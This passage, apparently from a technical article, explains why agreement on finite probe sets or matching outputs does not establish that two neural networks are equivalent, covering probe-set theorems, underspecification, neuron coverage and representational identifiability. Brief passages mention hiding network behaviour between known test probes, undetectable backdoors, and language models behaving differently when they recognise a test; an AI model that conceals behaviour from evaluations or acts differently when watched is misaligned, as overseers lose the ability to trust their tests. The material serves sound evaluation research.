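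The networks don't have to be large. Sarangi and colleagues prove the result for inputs between 0 and 1 using networks with three hidden units. For instance,

ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.5) + ReLU(x − 1)

is exactly the bump of height 0.5 described above.

When a network has many inputs, the gaps between probes are enormous. Suppose the pixels of a digit image lie between 0 and 1, and a bump covers all images within a distance of 100 from a, which allows an average change of 0.13 per pixel. This region takes up less than 10⁻¹²⁶ of the space of possible images, so uniformly random probes would almost certainly miss it. But it contains every slightly altered copy of a, so the bump matters a great deal if users often submit a.

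The 3/n limit on the disagreement rate assumes that the probes are drawn at random after both networks are fixed, so the construction doesn't contradict it. Someone who knows the probes in advance can place a bump between them or train a network to give the right answers on them. If a developer may be dishonest, agreement on a fixed, public probe set is therefore weak evidence that two networks agree on other inputs.

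### Moore's theorem and complete tests

Edward Moore proved a similar result in 1956 for finite-state machines. Such a machine is always in one of a limited number of states, and each input makes it produce an output and possibly change state. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and pushing the bar lets someone through only if it is unlocked. Moore showed that for any finite experiment on any machine, some other machines would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could distinguish them from the original.

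Vaandrager and Melse (2024) explain in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* why a finite set of tests can miss a difference between two machines. If the longest test has N inputs, the machines can behave identically for N inputs and differently afterwards. For example, a turnstile that works normally for its first 100 inputs and then stays open would pass every test of up to 100 inputs.

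A machine needs extra states to count inputs, so a limit on its number of states also limits how long the test sequences must be. If the known machine has n states and the other has at most m, trying every input sequence of length n + m − 1 will reveal any difference between them. The proof starts with the states of both machines in one group and splits it according to their outputs for one input, then for sequences of two inputs, and so on. Once a round produces no new split, no later round will. Each round that does split a group adds at least one more, and n + m states can form at most n + m groups, so there can be at most n + m − 1 such rounds.

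For a two-state turnstile and another machine with at most five states, that means sequences of six inputs. There are two possible inputs, so 64 sequences make a complete test if the tester can reset the machine before each one. "Complete" means any machine with at most five states that passes is equivalent to the original. The turnstile that counts to 100 would still pass, but it has more than five states.

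Vasilevskii and Chow independently found more economical complete tests in the 1970s. According to *Conformance Testing of Mealy Machines Under Input Restrictions* (2022), the number of tests in their method grows as

n² · k^(e+1)

where k is the number of possible inputs and e is the number of extra states allowed. For a machine with 10 states and 10 inputs, this is about a thousand tests with no extra states and a hundred million with five.

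Vaandrager and Melse consider a small limit on extra states unrealistic when nobody can look inside the machine, because adding one yes/no variable to a program can double the number of states. They propose assuming instead that every state lies within k steps of a state reached by a chosen set of input sequences. Several existing methods are also complete under this assumption, which allows the number of extra states to grow exponentially with k. But it still excludes a machine that gives wrong outputs only after a long and unusual input sequence.

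### What could play this role for networks

Limiting the number of units, the apparent counterpart to the number of states, does not ensure that a finite probe set can distinguish all ReLU networks. In *Finite Samples for Shallow Neural Networks*, Xia and Xu (2025) proved that for networks with one hidden layer and a fixed number of units, none of them redundant, every finite probe set fails to separate some pair. For example, two networks can share all their units except the last, which switches on only beyond all the probes, slightly further out in one network than in the other.

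A finite probe set can do more if one of the networks is known. For a network with m hidden units that switch on at different boundaries, Xia and Xu construct a set of (2m + 2) · m · d probes, where d is the number of inputs. This set distinguishes the network from every different one that needs the same number of units. With ten units and two inputs, it has 440 probes. Roughly speaking, the probes reveal the boundary of every unit, so another network of the same size has no units left with which to differ elsewhere. A network with one extra unit could still match the known one on every probe, because that unit could switch on beyond the last probe.

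Activation functions such as tanh are analytic, a stricter condition than smoothness, so a network built from them can't be exactly zero throughout a region unless it is zero everywhere. This rules out a true bump. Xia and Xu give an explicit probe set that works for all tanh networks of a given size, but it has about 819 million probes for ten units and two inputs. The theorem by Sarangi and colleagues mentioned earlier, which requires 2q + 1 probes for q adjustable weights and biases, reduces this to 83.

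In large networks, access to hidden activations further reduces the number of probes needed. If the activation function is also invertible, each probe gives one linear equation in each unit's weights and bias. A unit with 1,000 incoming weights and a bias has 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 probes are enough to solve for them. Sarangi and colleagues prove that the number of probes only has to exceed the width of the widest layer, apart from exceptional choices of probes and weights.

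A serious limitation of these theorems is that they assume outputs are known exactly. The softplus function, ln(1 + e^(kx))/k, is a smooth function that approaches ReLU as k grows. With k = 400, three softplus units can produce a bump about 0.25 high at x = 0.5. At 0 and 1 the same units contribute less than 10⁻⁴⁵, which is lost to rounding when a computer adds it to an output of ordinary size. In theory, almost any sufficiently large set of probes detects this bump, but in practice the set must include a probe close to 0.5.

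A more robust assumption limits how fast the outputs can change. Suppose the difference between two networks can change by at most K per unit of distance between inputs. If the networks agree on every probe, they differ by at most K · r at any input whose nearest probe is r away. The bump with c = K reaches this bound, so no better guarantee is possible from K alone. But keeping r small everywhere takes impractically many probes. For 784-pixel digit images, a grid with only two brightness levels per pixel contains 2⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10²³⁶.

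Far fewer probes are needed if the networks only have to be close on average. Sarangi and colleagues consider ReLU networks with L layers, q parameters and bounded weights, and draw a number of probes proportional to L · q · ln(q) at random from an input distribution. With high probability, every network of that architecture that agrees with the original on all these probes is close to it on average over that distribution, even if it was trained to match the original on the probes. The number of probes is still large, since q · ln(q) is about 14 million for a network with a million parameters, before multiplying by the number of layers and a constant that depends on the accuracy required.

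### A hundred runs of BERT

Ordinary training also produces networks that behave alike on standard inputs and differently elsewhere. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

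All 100 networks scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new examples from MNLI, the dataset used for training. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shallow rules. One such rule is that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. This rule wrongly predicts that "The doctor visited the lawyer" implies "The lawyer visited the doctor."

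The table shows how often the networks recognised that the second sentence did not follow, for five kinds of sentence on which the rule fails. Guessing would score 50%.

| Kind of sentence | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| With a prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| With a relative clause | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| With two nouns joined by "and" | 12% | 72% | 45% |
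| Passive | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every network scored at least 93% on sentences where the rule gives the right answer, so they differed mainly in how strongly they relied on the rule.

A probe set drawn from MNLI would have given little warning of this. On average, a pair of the networks agreed on 93.1% of MNLI labels. That is a good estimate of how often they would agree on similar sentences, but not on sentence types that are rare in MNLI. The passive sentences would not have helped either, because nearly all the networks failed on them.

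Later work suggests that the networks had learned two distinct kinds of solution. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues tested which of the 100 networks could be connected by a path through weight space that keeps training error low. The networks that did relatively well on the word-overlap sentences were in one connected region, and those that failed badly were in another.

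Small differences in test scores between runs can come mostly from the choice of test sentences. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The standard deviation of test scores across runs was 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. The paper estimates that these figures would be 0.21 and 2.08 points on an unlimited supply of similar sentences. The particular test sentences therefore accounted for over 90% of the variance for the smaller model, but most of the variance for the larger model reflected real differences between runs. The choice of test sentences cannot explain the 66-point gap on swapped subjects and objects, which is far too large.

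### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this is a general problem. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different networks that do about equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details such as the random seed then determine which network it returns.

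To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues train several networks that differ only in such details and confirm that they have similar held-out accuracy. They then run stress tests on them, which check behaviour that held-out data doesn't cover. A stress test may break the results down by subgroup, such as skin type, or use data from a different source, such as another instrument. It may also change individual inputs in a specific way and check whether the output responds as it should. If the networks' results vary widely, the training data did not determine that aspect of their behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues found evidence of this in all the applications they tested, including medical imaging and predictions from health records.

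Underspecification is different from a flaw in the training data that affects every network. In one study, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they suspected were cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Another network trained on the same photos would probably do the same, so the two could agree closely while both were wrong, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the mistake.

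When comparing networks on underspecified behaviour, it helps to add a group of probes for each kind of input that might matter and report a separate score for each group. A single average would hide most of the benefit. If 50 of 10,000 probes have swapped subjects and objects, disagreement on all 50 adds only half a percentage point to two networks' overall disagreement rate.

### Items that every network gets right or wrong

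As noted earlier, most held-out inputs are too easy to reveal differences between accurate classifiers, and some others are too hard. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) found that every network they studied was right on 46.0% of the ImageNet test images and every network was wrong on another 11.5%. Only the remaining 42.5% could reveal any difference in which images the networks got right. Networks of very different designs seemed to make similar decisions on the full test set, but clear differences appeared once the researchers removed the images that all the networks got right or all got wrong.

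The results of McCoy and colleagues show the same pattern. Of the 9,815 MNLI examples, all 100 networks were right on 6,526 and all were wrong on 526. Some of those 526 arguably had incorrect labels, while others required counting or knowledge of the world. The networks could disagree only on the 3,289 examples that at least one of them got wrong, so their average disagreement rate of 6.9% over the whole test set rises to about 21% on those examples.

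Like results from other probes chosen to be informative, the higher figure doesn't estimate disagreement in normal use. It also depends on which networks are in the study, because a weaker network would fail on some examples that the others all get right.

### Neuron coverage

Software engineers often check how much of a program's code a set of tests has run. Neuron coverage is a similar measure for networks, defined as the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold on at least one test input. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) give the usual argument for such measures, that higher coverage means the tests have exercised more of the network's behaviour and so probably left fewer faults undetected.

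Neuron coverage, the share of units that are on for at least one probe, would hint at a bump, since the unit that computes the bump is off on every probe. But full coverage doesn't guarantee that two networks agree beyond the probes. In the worked example, the five probes switch on both units of f and the only unit of g, so coverage is 100% for both networks. The networks still differ on inputs below −10, where g's unit switches off. Neuron coverage doesn't measure whether each unit has also been off, or which combinations of units have been on together. A network with 100 ReLU units could have up to 2¹⁰⁰ such combinations.

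Meaningless inputs can also produce high coverage. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined three tools that generate test inputs. They trained a separate model to estimate how likely each input was under the training distribution, and counted inputs that didn't belong there as invalid. On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid.

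In one example, the tool DeepXplore generated inputs for a small digit classifier with 52 units. A hundred valid inputs covered 69% of the units, and adding a hundred invalid ones raised this to 81%. With inputs from another tool, valid and invalid sets covered almost the same number of units. An ordinary program usually rejects invalid data before its main code runs, but a classifier processes noise and digits with many of the same units. Someone who adds probes just to raise coverage may therefore learn little from them about how networks handle real inputs, as happened with noise and convolutional networks.

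### Searching for disagreement

A more direct approach is to look for inputs on which the two networks disagree. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) did this to find out which image classifiers best predict human judgements. A simple version of the method chooses two classes, A and B, and adjusts an image x to maximise

min( f_A(x), g_B(x) )

where f_A and g_B are the probabilities that the two networks give to those classes. The score is high only if f is confident of A and g is confident of B, so at least one of them must disagree with a person who looks at the image.

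Golan and colleagues created images that different classifiers of handwritten digits or small photos label differently, and asked people what they saw. Networks that model how images are distributed predicted people's answers better than networks that only learn to assign labels, though no network fully explained the answers.

DeepXplore, a software testing tool, takes several networks trained on the same data and adjusts an input to increase both the differences between their predictions and neuron coverage. TensorFuzz, a related tool, can look for inputs on which a network and its quantised copy disagree. Dola and colleagues suggest adding the input's estimated likelihood to the search objective to keep the search close to realistic inputs.

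Agreement on probes never proves that two networks are equivalent, but a search that finds a single disagreement proves that they are not. An unsuccessful search is much harder to interpret, because these searches usually follow the slope of a score, and there is no slope where the networks agree exactly over a whole region. In the worked example, the difference between f and g is zero everywhere above −10, so a search that tries to increase it from any of the five probes would never move. The search works better for separately trained classifiers, whose probabilities nearly always differ a little. Like the boundary probes described earlier, the inputs it finds do not show how often the networks disagree in normal use.

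### Checking every input

If the weights are available, one can check all inputs to a ReLU network at once, without any probes, because the network is linear wherever none of its units switches on or off.

1. List the possible on/off patterns of all hidden units in both networks.
2. For each pattern, find the region of inputs that produces it. Both networks are linear there, so their difference is too.
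3. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising a linear function within linear limits, to find the largest and smallest difference in that region.
4. The networks are equivalent if every one of these values is zero.

The networks f and g in the worked example have three hidden units between them, so there are eight patterns. Only three of them occur on an interval of inputs:

| Inputs | f(x) | g(x) | Difference |
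|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0 | x | x | 0 |
| −10 to 0 | x | x | 0 |
| Below −10 | x | −10 | x + 10 |

The last row shows what the five probes missed. The same calculation can also show that two networks are close enough, by checking that the difference between them never exceeds a chosen margin.

Checking exactly whether two networks are equivalent is hard because there are so many possible activation patterns. Two networks with 100 hidden units each have up to 2²⁰⁰ between them, or about 10⁶⁰. Many of these may be impossible, and good software can rule out large groups at once, but every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Huang and colleagues note that verifying even simple statements about a network's inputs and outputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. Checking equivalence is no easier, because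 a fast equivalence checker could also verify statements of this kind. For example, it could verify that a network's output f(x) never rises above zero by checking whether ReLU(f(x)) is equivalent to a network that always returns zero. When Huang and colleagues wrote their survey in 2018, exact methods worked only for small networks.

Approximate methods are faster and can still cover every input. For example, after rounding a network's weights, one can calculate the largest possible change in each unit and use these limits to calculate those for the next layer. The limits are valid but often far too cautious. If a unit receives 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, and rounding changes each weight by at most 0.001, the unit's total could change by as much as 0.784, but only if every pixel is at full brightness and every rounding error has the maximum size and the same sign. Errors usually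 cancel to a large extent, so the limit overestimates the change, and the overestimate grows with every layer.

Deliberate concealment is harder to deal with. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some networks can be altered so that no efficient test using only inputs and outputs can distinguish them from the originals. Language models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In repeats of a cybersecurity scenario, the UK AI Security Institute (October 2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested.

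## Why matching outputs do not fix the internals

Two networks that give the same output for every possible input are functionally equivalent, but their hidden activations can still differ. How much they can differ depends on the kind of network and on the layer.

### Mixing the hidden units and unmixing them

A two-layer linear network has no activation functions and, in its simplest form, no biases. Its first layer multiplies the input x by a weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activations, and its second layer multiplies those by W₂:

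output = W₂W₁x

Now take any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁, and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The hidden activations change from W₁x to QW₁x, but the output stays the same for every x, because

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x

For example, let W₁ and W₂ both be the 2×2 identity matrix, so the network returns its input unchanged. Let Q have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), so its inverse has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The table shows the results for the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1).

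| | Original network | After inserting Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden activations for (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Hidden activations for (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Representational similarity matrix, first row | 1, 0 | 5, 3 |
| Representational similarity matrix, second row | 0, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Cosine similarity between the two probes | 0 | 0.95 |
| Outputs | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In the original network, the hidden-layer responses to the two probes have nothing in common. Inserting Q makes these responses look almost the same, but the second layer still separates the probes perfectly.

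CCA ignores every invertible linear change, so it rates the two hidden layers as identical, but CKA does not. If we add the probes (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so that each unit's mean is zero, the CKA between the layers is 0.72. With two units and these probes, no choice of Q can bring CKA below 0.71. But if the original activations vary equally in 100 independent directions, Q can bring it close to 0.1.

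A ReLU between the layers blocks most of these changes, because the network can't recover ReLU(a) and ReLU(b) from ReLU(a + b). Reordering the units or rescaling them by positive factors can still leave the outputs unchanged if the next layer's weights are adjusted to match.

### The full set of solutions

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every pair of weight matrices that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible training error. They assumed only that the hidden layer is at least as wide as the narrower of the input and output layers. The analysis doesn't depend on how training finds a solution.

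Inserting Q gives all the solutions only in special cases. Usually there are others, because the inputs may vary in directions irrelevant to the task. A network that separates cats from dogs could also record background brightness in its hidden layer, as long as the second layer gives it no weight or cancels it out. The training inputs may also never vary in some directions, and the weights for those directions make no difference to the training error.

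Braun and colleagues divide the solutions into regions by what each solution minimises besides the training error. "Size" in the table means the sum of the squared entries.

| Region | What it minimises | Does the training data fix the similarity matrix? |
|---|---|---|
| General solutions | Nothing further | No |
| Least-squares solutions | Size of W₂W₁ | No |
| Minimum representation norm | Size of the hidden activations plus size of W₂ | Yes |
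| Minimum weight norm | Size of W₁ plus size of W₂ | Yes |

In each of the two minimum-norm regions, one can still rotate or reflect the hidden activations without changing the similarity matrix. The two regions generally have different similarity matrices, so comparing one network from each gives an imperfect score even if both compute the same function.

To show how much freedom the unrestricted regions allow, Braun and colleagues used a task with 16 items, such as a pea. The network received a random code for each item and had to output 31 yes/no facts about its place in a hierarchy, such as whether it is alive and whether it is a plant. With 16 hidden units, the hidden activations for all the items formed a 16×16 table. They found a solution whose table, drawn as an image, shows an elephant.

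The trick places few restrictions on the task. Because the 16 random codes are linearly independent, W₁ can be chosen to produce any table of hidden activations. If the table's rows are also linearly independent, W₂ can be chosen to map them to the correct outputs. The elephant's similarity matrix has plenty of structure, but none of it reflects the hierarchy. In the minimum representation norm region, by contrast, items close together in the hierarchy always have similar hidden activations.

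This makes some common comparisons unreliable. Braun and colleagues moved networks at random through the different regions and tried to predict one network's hidden activations from another's by linear regression. Success depended mainly on which regions the two networks were in, and much less on whether they computed the same function. Correlations between similarity matrices also rose and fell unpredictably when either network came from the least-squares region.

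### What narrows the choice

Trained networks often do have similar hidden representations, so something must favour some solutions over others. Braun and colleagues considered three candidates.

Noise in the inputs is one. If independent noise with variance σ² is added to every input value, the expected training loss rises by

(σ²/2) · (size of W₂W₁)

The least-squares solutions minimise the training error, but that error depends only on the product W₂W₁, so inserting Q doesn't change it. Requiring good generalisation doesn't narrow the choice either, because the error on new data also depends only on the product, and almost any hidden layer can be part of a network with the best possible product.

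Noise in the weights is different. For suitably scaled noise, and apart from a constant, the expected loss grows in proportion to

size of the hidden activations on the training inputs + size of W₂

Only the solutions with minimum representation norm minimise this sum. In the 2×2 example with two probes, the sum is 2 + 2 = 4 for the original network and 7 + 7 = 14 after inserting Q. Small random errors in the weights therefore cause 3.5 times as much squared error in the altered network, even though the two networks are equivalent without noise. The altered network's output depends on subtracting large, similar activations, so small errors in the weights change it more.

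Braun and colleagues suggest that a preference for robust or small weights may explain why networks, and perhaps brains, develop similar representations. Training often includes a penalty on the squared weights, which favors small weights. If they are right, two networks may have similar hidden layers because of how they were trained, and not just because they compute the same function. A network trained without such a preference could have the same outputs and a very different hidden layer.

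### The same freedom in a ReLU network

Nobody has a full description of the solutions for ReLU networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits. They then adjusted its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted label of every training image to stay the same.

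That requirement is weaker than equal outputs, because the probabilities could change. The researchers therefore also made changes that exactly preserve the outputs on the training images:

- rescaling units
- adding "nuisance" units with random incoming weights and outgoing weights of zero
- duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
- changing the input weights in directions in which the training images never vary

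These changes could also hide the task's structure in the similarity matrix. Nuisance units are the clearest example. The output layer ignores them, but their arbitrary responses to the input affect any measure computed from the whole layer.

The effects of noise were similar to those in linear networks. Input noise harmed only the networks with changed weights in the unused input directions. Weight noise harmed the networks with rescaled, nuisance or duplicate units more than it harmed the original networks. For example, a nuisance unit starts to affect the output once noise makes its outgoing weights nonzero. Weight noise harmed the networks with duplicate units less than the other two kinds because the errors in the copies partly averaged out.

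The simulations show that nonlinear networks with equal outputs can also differ greatly in their internals, but not how often ordinary training produces such differences. The researchers built the elephants and nuisance units deliberately, and the original networks, trained from small random weights, had hidden layers that reflected the task.

### When equal outputs do fix the last representation

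For one large class of models, equal outputs determine the last hidden representation except for an invertible matrix like Q. These models turn the input x into a vector h(x), have a vector v_y for each label or token y, and score each option by the dot product of the two. The probabilities are

p(y|x) = exp(h(x) · v_y) / Σ_z exp(h(x) · v_z)

where z runs over all the options. Most language models work this way, as do many image classifiers. The vector h(x) is the embedding, and v_y is the unembedding of y.

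The theorem requires a diversity condition. If h(x) has M entries, the embeddings must vary in all M directions, and so must the differences between the unembeddings. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves the theorem in only a few steps.

1. Choose one option, y₀, as a reference. For any other option y, the logarithm of the ratio p(y|x)/p(y₀|x) is h(x) · (v_y − v_y₀), because the sum in the denominator cancels.
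2. Suppose a second model, with embeddings h′(x) and unembeddings v′_y, gives the same probabilities. Then h(x) · (v_y − v_y₀) = h′(x) · (v′_y − v′_y₀) for every x and y.
3. Choose M options for which the differences v_y − v_y₀ are linearly independent. Make these differences the rows of a matrix L, and make L′ from the second model in the same way. The M equations become Lh(x) = L′h′(x).
4. The matrix L is invertible, so h(x) = Ah′(x), where A = L⁻¹L′.

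The same matrix A works for every input. It is also invertible, because the embeddings of the first model vary in all M directions.

The condition requires more options than the embedding has entries. GPT-2, an early language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and embeddings of around a thousand numbers. But a classifier with ten labels can meet the condition only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units, and most such classifiers have far more. Some directions of the embedding then don't affect the output, so they can contain anything, such as the background brightness in the cat and dog example.

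When the theorem applies, CCA between the two sets of embeddings is exactly 1. If a linear classifier can read a property from one model's embeddings, such as whether a sentence is true, another linear classifier can read it from the other model's. CKA can still be low, as the 2×2 example shows.

### Nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two separately trained models never have exactly the same probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues proved that even if the KL divergence between two models is tiny, their embeddings need not be close to a linear match. Their construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions.

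1. Place the unembeddings around a circle of radius ρ. Give each input an embedding that points closest to the unembedding of its correct label, so that the embeddings form one cluster per label.
2. To make a second model, shuffle the labels around the circle. Move each cluster along with its label, keeping the angle between each embedding and the unembedding of its correct label.
3. Increase ρ in both models without changing the embeddings.

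Both models give the correct label the highest probability for every input. They rank the other labels differently because each label has different neighbours in the two models. As ρ grows, the correct label's probability approaches 1 in both models, so these differences affect the KL divergence less and less.

For instance, suppose there are six evenly spaced labels and an embedding of length 1 points straight at its label. Each neighbouring label then has e^(−ρ/2) times the correct label's probability. This ratio is 22% for ρ = 3, but only about 0.01% for ρ = 18. At ρ = 18, whether the neighbour of "truck" is "automobile" or "horse" hardly affects the KL divergence. But increasing ρ does not move the embeddings, and for many ways of shuffling the labels, no linear map turns one model's clusters into the other's.

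Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair of models.

| ρ | KL divergence | Average canonical correlation | Log-likelihood variance distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 | 1.318 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 | 1.317 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 1.317 |

The KL divergence falls almost to zero while the embeddings remain nearly uncorrelated. So two classifiers can both get arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different embeddings.

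Something similar can happen in ordinary training. Nielsen and colleagues repeatedly trained a CIFAR-10 image classifier whose embeddings had only two numbers each. The cluster of trucks lay between the automobiles and the ships in one run, and between the automobiles and the horses in another. The two networks had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the average canonical correlation between their embeddings was only 0.55.

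This experiment is weaker evidence than the theorem might suggest. The KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, which is not small, so the result shows only that networks with equal performance can have different embeddings. Two dimensions are also unusually few for ten labels. Each cluster has few close neighbours, and which ones it has may depend on chance. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, "truck" could be close to "automobile", "ship" and several other labels at once.

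### Distances that do bound the difference

KL divergence misses the shuffled labels because it gives so little weight to improbable options. The last column of the table comes from a stricter distance, which Nielsen and colleagues designed to treat all options more equally. Its main ingredient, for each label y, is

standard deviation over x of [ ln p(y|x)/s_y − ln p′(y|x)/s′_y ]

where p and p′ are the two models' probabilities. The scaling factor s_y is the standard deviation, over inputs, of ln p(y|x) − ln p(y₀|x), and s′_y is the same quantity for the other model. The distance takes the largest of these values over nearly all labels, along with similar values that compare labels for fixed inputs. Like NFARD, it uses logarithms, which magnify differences between small probabilities.

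Under a somewhat stronger version of the diversity condition, if this distance is ε, a suitable measure of dissimilarity between the embeddings is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of values in each embedding. The measure runs from 0 to 1, so the bound is useful only when ε is below 1/(2M), which is 0.25 for embeddings of two numbers and 0.0005 for embeddings of a thousand. The two CIFAR-10 networks were at a distance of about 1.55, so the theorem puts no useful limit on how much their embeddings differ.

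In practice, the distance and the dissimilarity still tended to rise and fall together. In tests on artificial data with networks 16 to 256 units wide, wider networks had more similar embeddings and smaller distances between training runs.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, replaced this rather complicated distance with a simpler one. The logits are the scores h(x) · v_y, shifted so that they average zero for each input. The logit distance d is the root mean square length of the difference between the two models' logit vectors. If μ is the variance of one model's logits in the direction in which they vary least, among the M directions available, then

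average canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d²/(Mμ)

A small KL divergence guarantees a small logit distance only if no option is too improbable. If every probability in both models is at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

d² ≤ (4 · (ln τ)²/τ) · KL

For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't be more than 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. A divergence of 0.001 would then guarantee only that d² is below about 23,000, which is too loose a bound to be useful in practice.

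This matters for distillation, in which engineers train a "student" network to imitate a "teacher". The usual method minimises the KL divergence between the two networks' outputs. The researchers compared this method with minimising the squared logit distance, on an artificial task with seven labels and on CIFAR-100, a set of photos in 100 classes.

| Task | Student trained on | Accuracy | Average canonical correlation with teacher |
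|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial | Logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Logit distance | 49.3% | 0.76 |

In a third test, the teacher had learned to classify images of birds and to represent attributes such as crest colour. A linear classifier could predict these attributes from the teacher's embeddings. Students trained on KL divergence classified the birds well, but a linear classifier could predict the attributes from their embeddings only slightly better than chance. Students trained on the logits classified the birds a little less accurately but kept much more of the attribute information.

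The experiments don't fully separate the choice of distance from how well each student learned. On the artificial task and the birds, students trained on the logits ended up closer to the teacher even in KL divergence, so some of their advantage may come from easier training. It is still striking that students with 99.9% accuracy on the artificial task had embeddings so unlike the teacher's.

### The steps before the last representation

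All these theorems concern only h(x) and the unembeddings. They allow h to be any function, so the two models can have different architectures and different numbers of layers, as long as their embeddings have the same length. If one of these theorems applies to two language models with identical outputs, their final vectors are the same up to a linear map, but the models may compute those vectors in different ways. One could even add nuisance units to every earlier layer without changing h(x).

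Nielsen and colleagues (2025) say that extending their analysis to earlier layers would first require identifiability results for those layers, which they describe as an open problem. Something inside a model is identifiable if the outputs determine it, apart from certain known ambiguities.

### Recovering the weights from the function

For some small networks, the outputs determine the weights almost completely, and so every internal step as well. Sussmann proved this in 1992 for tanh networks with one hidden layer. With a single input, such a network computes

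f(x) = d + Σᵢ aᵢ · tanh(bᵢx + cᵢ)

Besides reordering the units, one can reverse the signs of aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ together without changing the function, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Sussmann showed that nothing else is possible as long as the network is irreducible. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists what this rules out:

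- a unit with an outgoing weight aᵢ of zero
- a unit with an incoming weight bᵢ of zero, whose output is constant
- two units with the same incoming weight and bias, or with exactly opposite ones

An irreducible network with ten hidden units has 10! × 2¹⁰ (about 3.7 billion) equivalent weight settings, but they differ only in the order and signs of those units.

A reducible network has infinitely many equivalent settings. If two units have the same bᵢ and cᵢ, for example, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so weights of 3 and −1 give the same outputs as 1 and 1. Randomly chosen weights have zero probability of giving a reducible network, but Farrugia-Roberts argues that training doesn't produce random weights and may favour reducible networks because they are simple.

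*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the result to tanh networks with several hidden layers. It adds conditions that random weights almost always satisfy. For example, the biases in a layer must all have different absolute values, and certain ratios of weights must not be simple fractions.

Deep ReLU networks vary more in whether their function determines their weights. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert (2020) considered architectures in which no layer is wider than the one before, and for each they constructed a network whose function determines its weights up to reordering and rescaling. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) proved that when every layer is at least as wide as the input, such networks make up a non-negligible share of the possible weight settings.

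Neither result covers all the networks in these architectures. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks (2019)* describes a method that can often recover the weights in practice, but shows that a non-negligible share of networks have further ambiguities. One cause is a pair of units in consecutive layers that are never on at the same time. The earlier unit then sends a signal only when the later unit is off and outputs zero, so the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the network's output.

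In experiments on networks with random weights, Grigsby and colleagues found that the probability of a network having no such extra ambiguities fell towards 0 as the number of layers grew, and rose towards 1 as the layers and the input became wider together.

*The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) fully describes, for typical weights in one class of networks with two hidden layers, which other weights produce the same function. This led to a fast algorithm for deciding whether two such networks compute the same function, although the problem is hard for ReLU networks in general. The paper also gives examples of networks in which the function computed by each pair of consecutive layers determines that pair's weights, but the function computed by the whole network does not determine all of its weights. Checking a deep network piece by piece can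 therefore miss some of the ways its weights can change without affecting its outputs.

Like the theorems about finite probe sets, these ones assume that outputs are known exactly. Suppose we add two units to a tanh network, with contributions

tanh(bx + c) − tanh(bx + c + 0.000001)

The two terms almost cancel, so they never change the output by more than a millionth, whatever b and c are. If one copy of the network uses b = 1 for this pair and another uses b = 50, their outputs differ by at most two millionths. Both copies can be irreducible, so someone who knew the outputs exactly could work out which b each one uses. But someone who could measure the outputs only to five decimal places could not tell the copies apart, even though the added units respond very differently to the input.

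## Finding differences between networks whose outputs match

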